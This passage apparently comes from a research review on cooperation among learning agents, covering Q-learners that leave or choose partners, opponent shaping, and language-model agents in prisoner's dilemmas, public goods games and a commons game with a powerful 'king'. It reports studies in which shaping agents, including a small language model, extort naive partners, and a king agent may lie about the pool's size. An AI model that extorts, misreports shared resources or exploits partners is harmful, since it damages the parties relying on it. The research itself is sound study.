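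Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that two Q-learners in a fixed pair also learned to defect every time, even though a partner that stays can retaliate. At first each learner moves more or less at random, whatever the other has just done, so under the common payoffs defecting earns an average of 1.5 more per round than cooperating. Both soon defect, and a learner that then tries cooperating gets 0 instead of 1. Defecting hurts a learner mainly by teaching its partner to defect, and the learner can't easily trace that loss back to its own earlier moves.

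Experienced people in fixed pairs often cooperate when they expect a long game, so being locked in seems to help people more than it helps these learners. However, *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners trained against themselves can learn to cooperate. Its analysis centres on Pavlov, another name for win-stay, lose-shift.

### Choosing a partner by its last move

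Anastassacos and colleagues then let 20 Q-learners choose their partners. In each round, every agent saw the others' last moves and picked an agent to play with. The chosen agent could not refuse. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, which are the donation-game payoffs for b = 3 and c = 1 with 1 added to each.

The agents first learned to defect. After about 2,500 episodes (an episode is one complete game of several rounds), they had got better at choosing partners who had just cooperated, but they mostly defected against them. Cooperators were chosen often but earned no more than anyone else. From about 5,000 episodes, agents began to defect against partners whose record showed a defection, and exploitation fell. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome at about 10,000 episodes and was stable by about 15,000, with most agents playing Tit-for-Tat. When Anastassacos and colleagues paired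 the agents at random instead, they never learned to cooperate.

An agent had to play when chosen, so it could protect itself only by retaliating. But the others saw only an agent's last move, so a Tit-for-Tat player that had just punished a defector looked like a defector and attracted fewer partners. For a while, agents that always cooperated earned the most, because they benefited when others punished defectors and didn't lose potential partners by punishing defectors themselves.

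When agents experimented more often, the population moved through these stages faster but ended up less cooperative. With too little experimentation, it did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

### Opting out when the last move is visible

Agents in a marketplace may not be able to choose their partners freely. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) let agents leave a partner but not choose the next one. Before each round, either partner could end the pairing, which sent both to a pool for random rematching. Agents could see a new partner's last move, so a defector couldn't hide its latest defection by leaving.

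A population of 20 agents played for the common payoffs in episodes of 20 rounds. Populations of 40 and 60 gave nearly the same results.

| Episodes | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| 0–500 | To defect, while changing partners most of the time |
| 500–3,000 | To stay with any partner, or to follow Out-for-Tat, while still mostly defecting |
| 3,000–20,000 | To cooperate always or play Tit-for-Tat, as these two leaving rules became dominant |
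| 20,000–100,000 | To keep cooperating, with nearly 80% cooperation by the end |

Cooperation levelled off at about 85% by 200,000 episodes. With random matching, the agents quickly learned to defect, although they could still see each other's last moves. Records alone had not helped people cooperate either in the experiment by Corten and colleagues.

The agents learned whom to leave before they learned to cooperate. Leung and Turrini explain that Out-for-Tat, the rule of staying with cooperators and leaving defectors, is easier to learn than cooperation because staying with a cooperator is always good and leaving a defector carries no penalty. Once enough agents followed the rule, cooperators could find each other and stay together, and cooperating became advantageous. When Leung and Turrini forced every agent to follow Out-for-Tat from the start, cooperation rose sooner than when agents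 had to learn the rule, but it again ended a little above 80%.

Some of the remaining defection comes from the learning method. These agents choose their moves at random, with odds that favour higher Q-values. An agent whose Q-value for cooperating is 3 points higher than its Q-value for defecting still defects about 5% of the time.

### Opting out among strangers

Defect-and-run is difficult when new partners can see an agent's last move. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) removed this information, so an agent knew nothing about a new partner until they had played a round. This is close to Graser and colleagues' model of a marketplace of strangers, where cooperation from the first round cannot be an equilibrium.

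Russell and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times, again with 20 agents playing 20-round episodes for the common payoffs. Each agent learned one strategy for its first round with a new partner and another for all later rounds. After every round, it also decided whether to stay with its partner.

| Episodes | First round with a new partner | Later rounds with the same partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Agents learn to defect, and then mostly to stay | Most agents still leave whatever happens |
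| 100–10,000 | Little change | More defection; some agents begin to use Out-for-Tat |
| 10,000–100,000 | Little change | Out-for-Tat becomes the most common leaving rule |
| 100,000–1 million | Little change | Constant cooperation and Tit-for-Tat overtake constant defection |
| After 1 million | Defect, then stay | Mostly cooperation, with agents using Out-for-Tat or always staying |

Cooperation reached about 75% at 5 million episodes and stayed there. In the control runs with random matching, the agents quickly learned to defect.

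The learners had developed a trust-building phase on their own. Staying after the first round made sense because any replacement would almost certainly open by defecting too. Some agents learned an odder first-round rule, the reverse of Out-for-Tat, in which they left partners who had cooperated and stayed with those who had defected. Against a stranger who opens by cooperating, this is defect-and-run. But once nearly everyone opens by defecting, the rule hardly differs from always staying.

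With these payoffs, one opening round is too short to deter defect-and-run by itself. An agent that stays with one partner gets 1 in the opening round and 3 in each of the other 19, or 58 in an episode. An agent that defects for two rounds with each partner and then leaves gets 1 and then 5 from each, or 60 in an episode if every partner cooperates in the second round. Russell and colleagues note that an earlier two-player model, in which any deviation restarts the sequence, has no cooperative equilibrium for two-step sequences.

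Cooperation probably survived because defectors had trouble finding cooperators to exploit. In the run that Russell and colleagues examined closely, the cooperators had paired off with each other by 5 million episodes, and the defectors could exploit only other defectors. The same sorting lets Out-for-Tat survive in the evolutionary models.

A second opening round would solve the problem, since an agent that defected three times and left would average only 7/3 a round. When Russell and colleagues let agents learn a separate strategy for the second round, most learned to defect in the first two rounds and cooperate from the third. But cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes. Russell and colleagues think the wider range of strategies and the frequent changes of partner made it harder for agents to tell which strategies would work well in the long run.

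All this learning was slow. Five million episodes are 100 million rounds per agent, which would take bicycle agents that play once a week nearly two million years. Agents that could see a stranger's last move reached a similar level of cooperation in about a fiftieth of the time. To learn a trust-building phase by this method, agents would have to train in simulation, with simulated partners that resembled the real ones.

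### Leaving compared with punishing

Agents that can't leave a defector might punish it instead. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, compared direct punishment, by the defector's own partner, with third-party punishment, by an agent outside the pair. They trained populations of five agents for 2,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 20 times. At the start of an episode, agents either chose partners by reputation or got them at random. The agents then had to keep those partners for ten rounds and could punish after each round.

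An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. In one version, an agent that punished a defector got 7 points back, for a net loss of 3. No population learned to punish or settled into cooperation, even when agents could choose their partners. In the other version, an agent that punished a defector got 12 points back, for a net gain of 2, and every population learned to cooperate.

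Punishment therefore worked only when it was subsidized. Leaving a defector needed no subsidy in the opting-out experiments, because the agent that left lost nothing. However, Dasgupta and Musolesi's first version does not prove that choosing partners is useless without punishment. Their agents could choose only once in ten rounds, and they trained for 2,000 episodes, when the agents of Anastassacos and colleagues were still defecting too. This comparison of episodes is rough because the learning methods differ.

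When punishing defectors was profitable, third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and combining the two led to the most. But direct punishment with partner choice produced the highest total payoff, and the combination produced the lowest. Under direct punishment, agents eventually stopped punishing cooperators and had few defectors left to punish. Under third-party punishment and the combination, they kept punishing some cooperators, which lowered the payoffs of both punisher and punished.

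Under direct punishment, agents often punished cooperators early in training, which discouraged cooperation until about episode 350. An agent that leaves a cooperator by mistake also does some harm, but the cooperator loses only a partner. Partner choice raised cooperation somewhat and made it steadier under direct punishment, but slowed learning under third-party punishment.

### When one learner anticipates the other's learning

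The two opting-out studies use populations of at most 60 agents. Every agent uses the same learning rule, faces the same payoffs and can leave without penalty. No agent depends on a particular partner, so these experiments test exit between equals and provide no evidence about the amended bicycle contract, where only the buyer can leave. Research on opponent shaping removes one of these equalities by letting one agent take account of how the other learns.

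A naive learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. It changes its own strategy x to raise its payoff R(x, y), holding the partner's strategy y constant. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, instead raises R(x, y + Δy), where Δy is the change the partner is about to make. Since Δy depends on x, the agent can take into account how its moves will affect what the partner learns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts the researchers' surprise when two LOLA agents learned to play Tit-for-Tat without being told to.

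LOLA looks only a few learning steps ahead and relies on information about how its partner learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removes both limits. Its shaper picks a strategy, the partner plays against it and updates its own, and the cycle repeats 100 times. The shaper learns to maximise its total payoff over all 100 updates, so it can accept a loss now to change what its partner does later. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3.

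| Pair | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Shaper and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| Shaper and LOLA agent | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Two shapers | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner did worse than it would have done by always defecting. Press and Dyson's extortioners can't make a victim do worse than that, because they leave it better off if it cooperates. The shaper began by playing Tit-for-Tat until the learner was cooperating. It then alternated between something like extortion and plain defection, and the learner adjusted too slowly to keep up. When Lu and colleagues gave the learner enough computing steps to find a near-perfect reply each time, the shaper played an approximation of Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged −0.71.

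These figures come from the better of two training methods for each pairing. With the other method, the naive learner averaged −1.69, still far below the shaper's −0.745, while the shaper and the LOLA agent came close to mutual cooperation. The exploitation of naive learners is therefore the more robust result. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) also reports that every shaping method it tested against naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma produced extortion-like strategies.

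*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports an even more lopsided result between two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, trained further on the game. Two naive copies ended up defecting against each other and scored 1.00 a round each. When one copy was a shaper, it averaged 3.96 and its partner 0.10. The shaper started out cooperative, sharply reduced its cooperation, held steady while its partner kept cooperating, and then slowly cooperated even less. It updated its strategy only after its partner had updated five times. The side that adapted more slowly did better, as with the hosts and symbionts in the model of Hilbe and colleagues.

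Shaping can also help the partner. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs, but not the partner's, so that the shaper gained most from mutual cooperation. Every run then ended in mutual cooperation, and the naive partner averaged 2.86. A naive learner's outcome therefore depends heavily on what the other agent's owner rewards.

Two agents that can shape each other's behaviour may come to cooperate by trying to extort each other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) first trained agents against naive learners, and the agents learned to extort them. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both ended up cooperating. Mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents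 stayed in mutual defection. Without naive learners to observe, these agents had no way to find out that cooperating could change a partner's future behaviour.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) reached cooperation without building in this division between naive and learning-aware agents. Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy, without knowing which it faced, so it had to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and adapt. Adapting made it open to extortion, and when two such agents tried to extort each other, they learned to cooperate. Agents that trained only against each other ended in mutual defection. So did agents that knew from the start whom they faced, since they had no need to adapt during a game.

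Neither agent in this experiment could leave during a game, so learners can cooperate without that option if they have trained against a variety of opponents. The power to extort can lead equals to cooperate because both have it. An agent that can shape its partner but can't be shaped in return tends to exploit that partner, even if the payoffs are the same for both and neither can leave.

None of these shaping experiments let the victim leave, and an exit might not have protected it. The victims in the experiments by Lu and colleagues and by Garcia Segura and colleagues could have done better by defecting in every round, but they had not learned to. A learner that overlooks this option may also overlook the option to leave, or the shaper may cooperate just often enough to keep it from leaving. The workshop's owner could guard against this with a fixed rule outside the agent's control, such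 as ending the contract when average earnings stay below what another customer would pay. That rule would not help under the amended contract, which requires the workshop to serve out its term.

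## Language-model agents with fixed, changing and chosen partners

Q-learners need thousands, and sometimes millions, of episodes to learn which partners to leave. An agent built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, can use a game's written rules to choose its moves from the first round. Its training text almost certainly included discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. Its behaviour therefore depends less on experience within the game than on its training and the wording of its instructions.

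### The same partner or a new one every round

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms that might lead language models to cooperate when instructed to maximise their own points. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The six models played in every combination.

The games were a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player can invest and the other can share the return or keep it. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 more and the other $2 less, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both name $2.

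When the models played a game only once, with nothing added to it, the recent ones defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned first. The exception was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which cooperated about half the time but contributed nothing in about 80% of the public goods games.

The first two mechanisms, repetition and reputation, add rounds. Under repetition, the same players stay together, and each round has a 0.8 probability of being followed by another. Under reputation, each player gets new partners every round and a record of what those partners did in their last three rounds. A fuller version of the record also covers the partners' earlier partners.

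Mediation and contracts work within a single game. A mediator is a program that moves on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner delegates then gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing. A contract makes players pay each other depending on their moves. If anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2, the defector ends up with 1 instead of 3 and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0. Cooperating then earns more whatever the other player does. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

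The table gives average payoffs across the four games, on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-earning models gradually replaced the others.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After higher earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
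| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not simulated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | not simulated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation, though permanent defection is also an equilibrium. In practice, keeping the same partner raised payoffs by 52 percentage points, while changing partners every round raised them by at most 25 points, even when agents had a record to consult. These are averages over only four games, and the results for repetition and reputation varied widely from game to game.

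In the reputation condition, the agents punished partners with bad records but did little to reward those with good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. Yet they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Timing may partly explain this, since partners lacked a record only at the start.

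An agent could not refuse to play with a defector. It could punish one only by defecting too, which damaged its own record. The same thing happened to the Tit-for-Tat players among the Q-learners of Anastassacos and colleagues. The fuller record led to less cooperation, even though it shows whether an agent defected against a cooperator or another defector and so should have solved this problem. This may be because the models handled the longer history badly.

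People cooperate more when they expect a longer game, but these models did not. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated about equally with δ at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and under reputation they cooperated more when δ was lower. With these payoffs, a fixed pair can sustain cooperation once δ reaches 1/2, and cooperation becomes risk dominant at 2/3. All three values are above both thresholds, which makes the result for repetition less surprising. A test with a much lower δ would tell us more.

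Some models also earned far more than others, which the averages don't show. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% on the scale in the table, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. A contract moves payoffs from one player to another, so a player can earn more than it would from mutual cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The gap narrowed as the models that sometimes defected became rarer.

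None of the four mechanisms lets an agent choose to leave a partner. Repetition locks the players together, and reputation separates them after every round, even if they cooperated. An agent that rejects a contract or refuses to delegate must still play with the same partner. The results for a marketplace where agents keep good partners and drop bad ones therefore need not fall between those for repetition and reputation. In simulations by Graser and colleagues, free exit led to at least as much cooperation as locking partners together.

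Small models may hardly respond to a change of partners. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round in both conditions, Gemma fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi Mini rose from 28% to 50%. The comparison is flawed because the changing partners also had no memory of earlier rounds.

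### Choosing a group

An agent can also leave uncooperative partners by changing groups. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment that Özgür Gürerk and two colleagues ran with people in 2006. Seven copies of one model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In every round, each agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally within each group, so in a group of seven a contributor got back only 0.23 of each token.

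The groups differed in one rule, which let members of the sanctioning group spend further tokens to reward or punish each other after seeing the contributions. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the member punished.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
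|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

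People at first preferred the group without sanctions and later moved to the one with them. The 93% figure for people comes from the final rounds, while the models' figures cover the whole game. The rows for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning each come from a single run.

Llama came closest to the human participants in how much it contributed and which group it joined, but like every other model, it rewarded more often than it punished, while people did the reverse. A reward in this game moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the agent punished, so even rare punishments can noticeably reduce average earnings. Llama's contributions should have earned its agents about 51 tokens a round, but they averaged 46.8. GPT-4o's agents contributed less but never punished, and averaged 48.1.

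The reasoning models did worse. Agents running o1-mini gradually left the sanctioning group, and their contributions collapsed. They often justified their choices by self-interest, writing for example that they had no reason to contribute in a group without sanctions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not in itself lead to cooperation and may undermine it.

These tests date from early 2025, and the contrast between models with and without reasoning has since blurred. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models without reasoning also defect in single games. They told their agents to maximise points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no goal. GPT-4o contributed more than two thirds of its tokens in the Guzman Piedrahita study and usually nothing in the Tewolde study, but the Guzman Piedrahita study also offered sanctions and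 repeated rounds, so the difference has several possible causes.

The experiment also doesn't show what the freedom to change groups contributed, because no version kept the agents in one group. The experimenters reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so an agent could not avoid a particular free rider, and a free rider could change groups as easily as anyone else. Choosing the sanctioning group did not guarantee generosity, since o3-mini with medium reasoning always chose it but contributed barely half of its tokens.

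Agents may also ignore a chance to move. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, placed agents in societies of eight, split into two arbitrary groups, and had them share points for ten rounds. When one group was richer, members of the other did not join it on their own, even when moving was free. Many agents running on weaker models did move, though, if the richer group invited them first. An agent may therefore stay in a bad position without considering a good exit that is open to it.

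### Cutting ties and keeping them

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) let agents change individual partners. Eight agents started with $1 each and played 16 rounds on a network. Cooperating cost an agent 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. After each round, a program picked either a random neighbour that the agent could drop or a stranger that the agent could add. The agent knew what that candidate had done in the previous round.

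The agents ran on small free models. These are the cooperation rates when all eight used the same one:

| Model | Small-world network | Network with hubs | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% | 47% | 76% |
| Phi-3 | 32% | 40% | 43% |

Networks of Mistral or Llama 3 agents tended to gain links, while networks of Gemma 3 agents lost them, as one would expect if agents drop defectors and welcome cooperators. But agents could rewire the network in every version of the experiment, so the results can't show whether being able to rewire made them more cooperative. Mistral agents might well have cooperated in every round on a fixed network too.

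*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) covers fixed networks, but with different models, so its results can't be used for the missing comparison. On its ring networks, Claude and GPT-4 cooperated readily when all their neighbours did, and almost stopped cooperating when only one of their four neighbours did.

Fardnia and colleagues credit the random network's structure with raising cooperation, but that network also had fewer links than the small-world network. In their runs with mixed models, agents began with an average of 2.5 neighbours on the random network and 6.25 on the small-world network, so cooperating in the first round cost about 13 cents and 31 cents respectively. Agents had to defect once they could no longer afford to cooperate, which would happen sooner where cooperating cost more.

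Agents may narrow their contacts even when they have nothing to gain or lose. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave fifty Qwen3.5 agents different personas, a memory they wrote themselves and three messaging platforms, but no task. Each agent could write to or ignore anyone. Alisch and colleagues ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point.

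In all ten runs, the agents contacted many others at first and then settled into a few lasting pairs. A pair counted as sustained if it had been in touch for at least seven hours in a row. From one hour to the next, a pair in recent contact had a 57% chance of falling silent and a 4% chance of becoming sustained. Silent pairs had a 1.4% chance per hour of resuming contact, while sustained pairs had an 81% chance of continuing.

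Some pairs kept forming across the ten runs. Pairs that lasted in at least five runs were 2.7 times as common as chance would predict, even after allowing for how sociable each agent was. Agents' first two hours of contact predicted whether they would stay in touch better than similarity in personality, which helped little. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in those two hours were 24% more likely than average to last.

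This differs from Out-for-Tat because the agents had no payoffs, so none could defect or lose anything by leaving. But the result means that lasting partnerships in a marketplace would be weak evidence that agents were rewarding good behaviour, because they might form such partnerships anyway. Alisch and colleagues expect agents with a shared task to keep more contacts, though agents running Gemini 3.8 Flash kept more even without a shared task.

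### How much depends on the prompt

An experimenter's instructions to a model, known as the prompt, can change how it plays more than the rules do. In Fardnia and colleagues' study, agents with neutral instructions cooperated 65% of the time. Telling them to maximise society's wealth raised this to 93%, and even telling them to maximise their own wealth raised it to 89%. In the runs with mixed models, cooperation differed by only 10 percentage points across the three types of network.

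Even the layout of the instructions can matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Every prompt described the agent as strategic and intent on maximising its payoff, but presented this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. With GPT-5.2, agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given the paragraph. The gap was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2.

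By comparison, having an exit raised cooperation among Wilson and Wu's students by about 13 points in their first choice. A change of layout could easily hide an effect of that size in GPT-5.2. However, Ye and colleagues found that changing how they presented the record of past moves made little difference to cooperation, while describing the game in moral terms increased it.

Chen's results suggest that behaviour is more stable when agents have their own points at stake and when the models are stronger. When agents had to divide ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider, the group label alone shifted the split by a median of about 6 points on the models that responded to it. When agents could keep points for themselves, this shift fell to about 2, and what they had seen their group do mattered more. On GPT-4.1 mini, the effect of the group's behaviour disappeared when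 Chen rewrote the instructions in plain prose, but on the nine stronger models where it was robust, it held under all four wordings.

Other models are so rigid that changing the rules has little visible effect. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that people typically cooperate in 20% to 50% of prisoner's dilemma choices, while each model it tested either cooperated far more often or never did. In a game about preventing a shared loss, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) found that models whose partners contributed their fair share gave almost the same amount whether the risk was low or high. Yet the best response was to contribute nothing when the risk was low and a fair share when it was high.

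According to *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma based their choices more on their own last move than on their partner's. An agent that mostly repeats its own last move gives its partner little reason to cooperate, whether or not either can leave.

### What a test of exit would need

No known experiment compares the same language models with and without an exit option while keeping everything else the same. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) let agents end a match after any round and move on to the next opponent in all three conditions. They varied whether the agents competed in teams, so the differences they found reflect team play rather than exit.

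The nearest thing to a test is a banking simulation in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026). In each of twelve rounds, fifteen depositors decided whether to withdraw their money from a bank. The bank could survive if they stayed, but withdrawals forced it to sell assets at a discount, which made staying riskier for the rest. Across seven models, 77% of the banks failed when depositors could withdraw freely.

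The failure rate fell to 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing and could not rejoin. In another version, the bank paid depositors for binding promises to stay until the end of a term. Across all of Fu and colleagues' simulations, early participation was only about half as high under this stricter rule as under coalitions.

Limiting exit seems to have helped these agents, but coalition members also learned how much money the others had committed, which may have reassured them. Leaving early protects a depositor at the expense of everyone who stays, and it is not a response to a partner's cheating. Wilson and Wu's game was similar when the partner who left got more.

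A direct test could have the same models play the donation game, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, under three rules: nobody can leave, either partner can leave for a fixed payoff, or either can leave for a new partner whose past they can't see. In theory, agents who can't leave can cooperate immediately, while strangers who can leave need a trust-building phase.

Language models might skip that phase and cooperate with every stranger, which would leave them open to defect-and-run. The experimenters should add a few agents programmed to use that strategy and test whether the models learn to protect themselves. The fixed payoff for leaving should take at least two values, one below the payoff for mutual defection and one above it. If cooperation rose even when the payoff for leaving was too low to make it worthwhile, the models would resemble Wilson and Wu's students.

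Experiments also need to control for wording, because an exit option adds at least a sentence to the prompt and a command to the list of moves. The agents without an exit could get a sentence of the same length about a command that has no effect on the game. Experiments should also test each rule in several wordings and layouts, on several families of models. If the effect of exit reversed between layouts, the result would be better evidence about the prompt than about exit.

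The payoffs should leave room for change, since a model that always cooperates can't become more cooperative. The experimenters could also lower δ to 0.2, where even a locked-in pair has no reason to cooperate, to check whether the agents respond to incentives. If the agents cooperated as much as before, finding no effect of exit would be weak evidence that exit doesn't matter.

Agents that play with each other influence one another, so experimenters should count each population as one observation, however many moves its members make. They should also record what agents earn after leaving, because exit can raise the cooperation rate without raising welfare.

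## Language-model agents when one party holds more power

In most of the CoopEval games, every agent had the same moves. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one language-model agent more power than the others, and none of them could leave the game.

Four agents, all running on the same model, share a pool of money that starts at $120. In each round, an agent can take up to $30, in multiples of $3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good. The game lasts at most twelve rounds, and the agents know how many are left. An agent's payoff for the round is

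(what it took)/3 + (what everyone left in the pool)/4.

An agent that takes another $3 gains $1 directly but loses 75 cents from its share of what remains, so it gains 25 cents overall. Each of the other three agents loses 75 cents. If nobody takes anything, each agent gets $30 a round. If each takes $15, the most that still lets the pool refill, each gets $20. If each takes $30, each gets $10 and the pool is empty.

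Borah compared four versions:

- In the equal game, all four agents choose at the same time.
- In the boss game, three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and then chooses, with the same $30 limit.
- In the king game, three peasants choose first, and the king may then take everything that is left.
- In the misreporting game, the king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose. It may lie, and the peasants cannot see the true figure.

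In one run of the king game, with GPT-4o-mini in all four roles, the peasants took $42 between them and left $78. The king took $72, for a payoff of $25.50, which left $6, and the pool collapsed in the first round. If the king had taken $18, its payoff would have been $21 and the pool would have refilled to $120. Taking $72 instead gained it $4.50 that round but gave up eleven more rounds. In its written reasoning, the king compared several amounts by that round's payoff alone and described $72 as leaving "a reasonable amount in the pool for regeneration".

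### How long the pools lasted

Borah ran each game five times with each of eleven models. These are the results for all 55 runs of each game:

| Game | Runs that reached round 12 | Average rounds played | Average payoff for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 52 | 11.7 | $894 |
| Boss | 36 | 9.5 | $712 |
| King | 15 | 5.0 | $340 |
| Misreporting king | 7 | 3.7 | $249 |

The models could not leave the equal game either, yet it nearly always reached the last round, so being locked in was not enough to make them empty the pool. They emptied it when one of them could also act last and, above all, take without limit.

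The averages hide large differences between models. This table gives the number of runs, out of five, that reached round 12:

| Model | Equal | Boss | King | Misreporting king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
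| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The kings that emptied the pool took a lopsided share, but they shrank the total so much that they usually hurt themselves as well. GPT-4o-mini's agents averaged $258 each in the equal game, while in the king game the whole group averaged $42. A king that cared only about its own total would have kept the pool full until the last round.

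Exploitation lasted longer in the boss game. GPT-5's boss took about $30 in every round, while its workers took about $9 each until the last round. The pool kept refilling because the workers took little enough to offset the boss's larger share. These amounts imply that the boss earned about $293 over the game and each worker about $216, compared with $231 each in the equal game. DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash followed much the same pattern. The $30 limit prevented these bosses from destroying the pool, but it let them benefit from the workers' restraint for twelve rounds.

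Workers may take less before a boss has asked for anything. In one run, an o3 worker reasoned that the boss would probably take $30, so the workers should take about $10 each to keep the pool full. The worker took $9. The boss, also o3, then took only $9 because it thought taking more might provoke the workers.

### Fear of the king

A pool can collapse for reasons other than a greedy king. Many peasants running on o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they should take the full $30 first. This fear can be self-fulfilling. If all three peasants take $30, only $30 is left in the pool for the king. If the king leaves it there, the king gets $7.50 and the pool grows to $60, which the peasants could empty in the next round. A king that expects them to do so does better to take the $30 and get $10.

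GPT-4o's agents escaped the trap by expecting restraint from each other. In one run, the king took nothing in the first round and said it wanted to encourage the peasants to hold back. On average, GPT-4o's kings took modest amounts through round 11 and then about $75 in round 12. Both kings and peasants explained the change by saying there were no later rounds to preserve the pool for. People also often stop cooperating near a known end.

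With Gemini 3.1 Flash, the peasants exploited the king instead. They took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round of the king game, while the king did so in only one round out of twelve. Because the peasants moved first, the king had to either make up for their excess or lose the pool. An extortioner has a similar advantage over a partner who adapts. The right to take everything is therefore of little use to a king that wants the game to continue.

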